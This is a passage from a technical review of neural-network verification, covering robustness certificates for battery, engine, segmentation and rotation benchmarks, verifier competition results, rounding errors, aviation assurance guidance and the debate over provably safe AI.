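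Because Pal's 100 inputs were consecutive, a perfect score on them doesn't support a statistical claim about normal use. If Pal had drawn them independently and at random from normal use, a perfect score would have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 97 per cent of such inputs were locally robust. Proving global robustness requires varying x as well as x′, for instance by analysing two copies of the network side by side and bounding the difference between their outputs for every permitted pair of inputs.

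### An engine network that was often wrong without noise

The second network estimates how many operating cycles a turbofan engine has left before it needs repair or replacement. The data come from a simulator, and Pal tested 100 consecutive inputs from one engine. Pal allowed estimates to differ from the true value by up to 10 cycles. The table below gives PR at the noise levels in Pal's results table, although Pal's text lists them as 0.1, 0.5 and 1 per cent.

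| Noise level | One feature, one step | One feature, all steps | All features, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 2.5% | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| 5% | 13 | 8 | 13 |

The network's low score of 13 per cent at the lowest noise level is due mostly to inaccuracy rather than fragility. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of its typical error, is 17.02 cycles, already more than the 10 cycles allowed.

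The overlap scores separate proven violations from undecided cases. For noise at a single time step, POR was also 13. The 13 certified inputs account for all of it, so for the other 87 the computed range did not overlap the allowed band at all. This proves a violation even though the analysis over-approximates, because the computed range contains every real output, including the one for the original input. The network was therefore wrong by more than 10 cycles on 87 of the 100 inputs before any noise was added. The battery network's score of 0 per cent left the question open, because its ranges did overlap the band.

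The network predicted 13 inputs well enough, and the analysis certified all of them against noise at one time step. When one sensor could vary by 5 per cent at all thirty steps, the analysis certified 8 of the 13. These fractions describe robustness much better than 13 and 8 per cent do, although 13 inputs from one engine are a very small sample. Unlike the battery network, this one has convolutional layers that combine neighbouring time steps, which explains why noise at earlier steps mattered.

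The engine network has no certificate for the broadest type of noise, which affects all features at all time steps. Pal left it out because of the computation required, adding that such noise is unlikely in industry. Varying one sensor at all time steps already took 108 seconds per input at the 5 per cent level.

Pal also set out to verify monotonicity, here the property that the estimate of remaining life only ever falls. The printed definition, for an input x and a nearby input x′, is

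for all x′ there exists δ such that x ≤ x′ ≤ x + δ implies f(x′) ≤ f(x)

Every function satisfies this definition, even the rising function f(x) = x. For x = 0 and x′ = 1, choosing δ = 0.5 puts x′ outside the range, so the condition doesn't apply to it. To exclude any function, the definition must fix one δ first and then require the inequality for all x′ in the range.

The check fitted a straight line to the successive estimates. The line's downward slope guarantees only a downward trend, although Pal says it "guarantees" that the estimate decreases. For example, the best-fitting line through the values 10, 6, 8 and 4 falls by 1.6 per step, even though the values rise from 6 to 8 at the second step.

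A real proof of a similar property is possible. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, examined a network that detects wildfires in infrared images taken from aircraft. They required that its confidence never drop below the starting level as the fire signal grows to twice its original strength. For each image they added a first layer that computes

background + s × fire pattern

The strength s, which could take any value from 1 to 2, became the only input. The verifier proved the property in 1,134 of 2,011 cases (56 per cent) and found a counterexample in the other 877. Each proof covers every strength in that interval for one background and one fire pattern. The property is weaker than full monotonicity because confidence may rise and then fall, as long as it stays above its starting level.

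### Darkening, rotation and blur

The wildfire proof concerns a semantic perturbation, which is a change defined by its meaning, such as darkening, blur or rotation, rather than by a limit on each input value. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) explains that such changes are usually too large for norm-based verification to handle. Rotating a black-and-white image by a few degrees can turn a white pixel at an edge black, a change of 255 grey levels. An L-infinity box of that size contains every possible image, so no useful classifier could be proved robust across it.

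Researchers describe a change to an image by a few parameters and verify all their permitted values. Brightness is the easiest case. Adding the same amount β to every pixel moves the image along a straight line, which a star set represents exactly with one basis vector. This line can be far longer than the small input sets in the VGG16 experiments, but its certificate still doesn't cover an image that is half in shadow.

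Pal's benchmark for segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, tests a darkening too small to see. Pal took 100 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, and let one to five pixels brighter than 150 darken by one grey level out of 255. On average, the analysis certified the labels of at least 783.88 pixels per image for the three networks tested. These results don't cover changes to more than five pixels or changes of more than one grey level.

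The type of attack and two of the three networks come from *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021), which extended verification from one label per image to one per pixel. Its "relaxed" analysis saves time by solving linear programs for only some neurons and using quick estimates for the rest. These estimates widen the computed ranges of neuron values, but the ranges remain sound.

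Pal's benchmark also includes proposed pass marks for these scores, but the printed formula applies them to the wrong image. In the worked example, darkening changes the labels of 2 of 16 pixels, so the share of robust pixels falls from 1 to 0.875. The required range is 0.9 to 1, so the network should fail. But the printed condition tests the score for the unperturbed image, which is 1, so the network passes.

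Later work on segmentation has partly moved to weaker guarantees. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* proposes a probabilistic method for networks with many outputs. Unlike a certificate, a probabilistic guarantee can hold even if a small share of the inputs violates the requirement.

Rotation is harder to model than brightness because each pixel's value follows a curve as the angle changes. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, enclose each curve between two straight lines. For the lower line, they fit a line below the pixel's values at a few sampled angles. They then calculate how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change, and lower the line enough to keep it below the curve between the samples. If the gap is 0.03 in the middle of an interval 0.1° wide and can change by at most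 0.5 per degree, it is at least 0.03 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005 throughout the interval.

With this method, Cohen and colleagues certified 98 of 100 handwritten digits for every rotation up to 30° either way. These were all the digits the network classified correctly without rotation. Of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the network classified 74 correctly, and they certified 65 of those for rotations up to 10°. Reporting both the number classified correctly and the number certified avoids the confusion in the engine study. On TinyImageNet, which has more varied images, they certified 18 per cent for rotations up to 5°.

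A certificate for a range of angles requires every part of the range to pass. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) divided rotations of up to 40° either way into 200 intervals. The analysis verified 82.1 per cent of the intervals, but only 15 per cent of the images passed on all 200. An average over intervals, like PR over test inputs, can therefore be high even when most images have no certificate for the full range.

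Even a complete certificate covers only rotation as the formula defines it. Cohen and colleagues compute each new pixel as a weighted average of neighbouring pixels in the original image, and the formula gives zero for points well outside that image. The rotated pictures therefore have black corners. A camera that really turned would record more of the scene there, and the light might change as well. If the camera moves to a new position, the change of viewpoint needs another model, which *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) provides. (A homography describes how a flat surface appears from different positions.)

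With blur, the model of the change may itself be an approximation. In the wildfire system, the sensor spreads a distant fire over 5 × 5 pixels. The manufacturer supplies a formula for the spread, but it contains operations that verifiers don't support, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the formula and placed it in front of the detector. This network's four inputs are the fire's horizontal and vertical position within a pixel, the amount of blur and the fire's intensity. The verifier proved that the detector still finds the fire under every permitted combination of these inputs for 548 backgrounds, found counterexamples for 212 and reached its four-hour limit on 1,251.

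The 548 proofs apply to the network that imitates the blur. Refaeli and colleagues found that its errors on validation data were smaller than the sensor's noise, and they consider them negligible. But they tested only samples, and a small error in the patch could still push a borderline score below the detection threshold. They plan to verify the blur network too. If they proved a limit on its error, they could extend the certificates to the manufacturer's formula by letting each of the 25 pixels vary by that amount in the analysis.

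## From a local certificate to a safety argument for a whole system

A proof that covers every permitted blur or rotation still applies to only one network and one set of inputs. An assurance argument is a structured case, supported by evidence, that a whole system is safe enough for a stated use. A certificate can support such an argument only if a verifier can handle the network engineers intend to deploy, and many networks are still too large or contain layers that are hard to analyse.

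### How large a network verifiers can handle

The largest network in the field's 2026 contest was VGG16, the image classifier from Pal's attack experiments, which has 138 million parameters (trained weights). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for VGG16. Thirteen tools took part, up from eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool solves a case by proving the property or finding a counterexample. NNV came fifth in the main track, solving 1,991 of 3,373 cases, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164.

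| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Cases | Solved by NNV | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 177 | 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft equipment | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 105 | 160 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 0 | 123 |

A network's operations can also make it hard to verify. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth of VGG16's parameters, yet α,β-CROWN solved a smaller share of their cases. Transformers use attention, an operation that multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, as LSTM gates do.

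α,β-CROWN gains speed by keeping less information than a star set. It encloses each ReLU between one straight line above and one below, then works out what those lines imply for the output. In the first section's example, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) with x from −1 to 1, the line above the first ReLU is (x + 1)/2. Any line s(x − 0.5) with a slope s from 0 to 1 lies on or below the second. This gives

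y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − s(x − 0.5)

A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 1, and a slope of 1 gives 1.5. The tool searches for the best slope, here 0.5, which gives 0.75. This matches the triangle method's bound without requiring a linear program. Where a bound is too loose, the tool then splits the problem. For x below 0, y is 0. For x above 0, the first ReLU equals x, and a slope of 1 gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which is the true maximum.

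Graphics processors do this arithmetic quickly, but their memory limits the size of the network they can handle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note that standard programs must hold the weights and slopes on a single processor. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, they adapt techniques from large-scale model training to spread this data over several processors.

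The latest version of Pal's tool mostly expands the range of problems it can handle. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) added graph networks, video classifiers and changes to a network's weights, and included Pal's work on time series of varying length. They also compared exact analysis with the less precise triangle method on 20 cases from one aircraft collision-avoidance property, with a limit of 15 minutes each. Exact analysis proved 8 and ran out of time on 9, while the triangle method proved 10, in under a second each on average.

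For networks that neither method can handle, NNV3 offers a probabilistic mode. It runs the network on random inputs, fits a simpler model to the results, and uses that model's errors on a fresh sample to set the size of the output set. Tumlin and colleagues used this mode to check three properties of a small object detector in about two minutes each. With 99.9 per cent confidence, at least 99.9 per cent of new inputs from the same distribution give outputs inside the computed set.

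Each property needed 9,230 fresh samples, a number that follows from elementary probability. If more than 0.1 per cent of inputs fell outside the set, the chance of seeing at most one such input among 9,230 would be below 0.1 per cent. The guarantee does not cover the worst case. On a camera taking 30 frames a second, a miss rate of 0.1 per cent would mean one frame outside the set about every 33 seconds, and an attacker could search for those frames.

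StarV, a 2025 tool by Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues, can instead calculate how likely a violation is by attaching a probability distribution to the weights of a star set. The accuracy of the result depends on whether that distribution describes the inputs the system receives in use.

NNV does not yet support attention, but other researchers have begun to certify small language models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, on inputs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words). For 45 of 50 inputs, they certified that the predicted next token would stay first among the 20 leading candidates. They could certify that it would stay first among the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for 20 of the 50.

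These certificates cover very small changes. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and Zhang and colleagues perturbed those numbers by 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token. No rewording of the prompt falls within that range, so the certificates don't apply when a user changes one word. The bounds for the whole model also rely on an error estimate from sampling, which Zhang and colleagues double as a safety margin. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but a sampled estimate could still be too low. They have a formula that would replace the estimate with a proved bound but give looser results.

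### Wrong proofs and computer arithmetic

A verifier is a program and may contain errors. In the 2026 contest, the organisers recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, one from α,β-CROWN and none from NNV as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They recorded 955 such answers from Agate, which its developer blames partly on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

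NNV has no recorded errors in the contest, which is encouraging but limited evidence that its proofs are correct. One benchmark hides counterexamples to catch tools that wrongly report a network as safe. α,β-CROWN made its only recorded error on that benchmark, and NNV solved none of the cases in it. The organisers' list of network types also contains no LSTM, so the contest did not test the layer for which Pal's published rule fails.

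The scoring cannot confirm a proof of safety either. When tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must produce a counterexample, or the claim of safety stands. SobolBox, which searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, earned credit for 204 claims of safety, although its developer describes such claims as "high-confidence but unsound". On the vision transformers, ACT received full marks for reporting all 200 cases safe, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT's answers may all be right, but nobody had to check a proof. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

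Computer arithmetic can make a correct proof inapplicable. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas deployed networks round after every operation. A one-neuron network shows how much this can matter:

y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000, with x from 0 to 1

In exact arithmetic, y = (x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 equals x, so a verifier could prove that y is at least 0.5 whenever x is. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the representable numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so the computer rounds x + 100,000,000 back to 100,000,000 and returns y = 0 for every permitted x. Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but small rounding errors can still change a result close to a limit.

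To deal with this problem, the contest's organisers in earlier years accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they required the input to satisfy the conditions exactly. If the output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but its answer could not overturn another tool's proof. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but PyRAT, a French verifier that came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

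Small devices often store weights with fewer bits, which changes the network. NNV3 can treat this rounding as a perturbation of the weights. Tumlin and colleagues allowed every weight in one layer of a digit classifier to change by up to 0.2 per cent of the layer's weight range, which is about the error from 8-bit storage. They certified 69 of 100 images. However, they changed only one layer at a time, and compression usually rounds the weights in every layer. NNV3 also does not model the device's fixed-point calculations.

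### The autoencoder and its controller

Suppose a controller reads the sensor signal rebuilt by the five-layer network in Pal's autoencoder study, and tolerates an error of up to 0.0389, the limit Pal certified at all 100 time steps. The certificate then shows that the network meets the controller's requirement for this signal and this spike fault. A safety argument for the whole system needs four further claims.

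The specification has to cover the hazard. A limit on each reading suits a controller that responds only to the current value. A controller that adds up readings could accumulate an error of 3.89 over 100 steps. For one that responds to the change between neighbouring readings, the error in that change could reach 0.0778, twice the certified limit. The requirement also treats the spike as a fault to remove. If a real surge in pressure or current looked the same, a network that met the requirement would remove the surge from the readings the controller receives.

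Inputs in the field also have to lie within certified sets. Pal's result covers one recorded signal with one specified fault. A second spike, a slow drift or a sensor stuck at one value would need its own analysis. Software could check whether each incoming signal lies in a certified set, but a new signal of 100 readings would almost never fall inside a narrow set around an old recording.

The deployed program must compute the same function as the verified model, with rounding errors small enough that they don't use up the remaining margin. Its output must also arrive on time. If the controller needs a reading every 10 milliseconds and the network takes 15, the certificate does not cover the delay, because it applies only to the output's value.

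Finally, the rest of the system has to behave as the argument assumes. A controller's actions change the machine, and the machine's response changes the next sensor readings. A proof about one pass through the network does not cover this loop. NNV can partly address this by analysing the network together with equations for the machine it controls, but the result then depends on those equations.

A certificate removes doubt about only one claim in the argument. If engineers were 90 per cent confident in each of the other four, their confidence that all four hold could be as low as 60 per cent, however rigorous the proof.

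Pal acknowledges several of these limits. The experiments use offline data, meaning recordings analysed afterwards, and do not address real-time or memory constraints. Pal also describes the link between the robustness metrics and industrial needs as weak, which affects how the scores can be interpreted. Only the controller's requirements can settle whether the autoencoder's score of 95 per cent at the tighter tolerance of 0.0233 is good enough. It may be excellent if the five failing steps are harmless, but unacceptable if one of them triggers a shutdown.

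### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation regulators already require evidence for each stage of a system's development. Pal cites *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace. Its main example is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of aircraft equipment, a task close to the one in Pal's engine study. The report presents formal methods as a source of evidence for particular objectives, such as showing that small input changes do not cause large output changes. Meeting these objectives is one part of a much longer development process.

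NNV produced 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples on the contest's benchmark, which shows that current tools can handle networks for this task. The mathematics is therefore less of a barrier in this part of aviation than the requirements around it.

EASA's later guidance, a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, sets out many of those requirements. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and show that the trained model is stable. Developers must verify the model again after converting it to run on aircraft hardware, because the conversion may change its behaviour.

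Pal's certificates could serve as evidence of stability for the inputs they cover. Those inputs come from recorded data, which may not represent real operation. Pal also did not analyze timing or memory, so the certificates do not address the hardware stage. A developer would also have to derive the tolerance from the aircraft's safety requirements, whereas Pal chose tolerances to demonstrate the method.

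### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend formal guarantees from components like these to advanced AI in general. The arguments for and against this come from other researchers, not Pal.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building a safety guarantee from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in that world model or bounds the probability that it does. In Pal's battery study, the small counterparts to these parts are a box of possible sensor noise, a band around the true charge, and NNV. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that people could leave the search for proofs to a powerful AI and check the results with a short program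 they trust.

Recent experience supports the claim that AI can do much of the technical work. In two months, two researchers at Stony Brook University used the AI coding assistant Claude Code to create Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 contest. It solved 3,108 cases, over a thousand more than NNV, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. But using AI to write good verifiers still leaves open the question of what they should prove.

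In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof concerns symbols in a model rather than the physical world. Dickson argues that the most worrying threats involve combinations of people, biology and machines that are too complex to model well enough for strong guarantees. Even a good model would need accurate measurements of the world's current state, which are often unavailable.

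A supporter can reply that a world model need not be exact. A proof of safety still holds if the model allows every outcome that could really happen, even if it also allows some that could not. The triangle method is sound for the same reason. But the objection is still serious, because the triangle can be shown to contain every output of ReLU only by using ReLU's known formula, and nobody has a formula for human behaviour that would show that a model omits nothing important. Making the model broader reduces the risk of omission, but no useful system could be proved safe under a model that allows almost anything.

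Dickson's objection is weaker for a battery than for a general-purpose assistant, because engineers can describe and test a battery's physics. To verify an assistant, even a perfect verifier would need a mathematical definition of a harmful conversation, and there is no agreed definition.

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, therefore need arguments that do not depend on a proof about the whole system. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds. A developer may argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or, for very advanced systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The evidence comes largely from tests of the model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards.

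Such tests can examine harms that nobody knows how to specify formally, but like any testing, they can miss a failure. Formal proof could still support parts of these cases. For example, the software that isolates a model from the internet is far smaller than the model, and engineers can state its purpose much more precisely than "do no harm".
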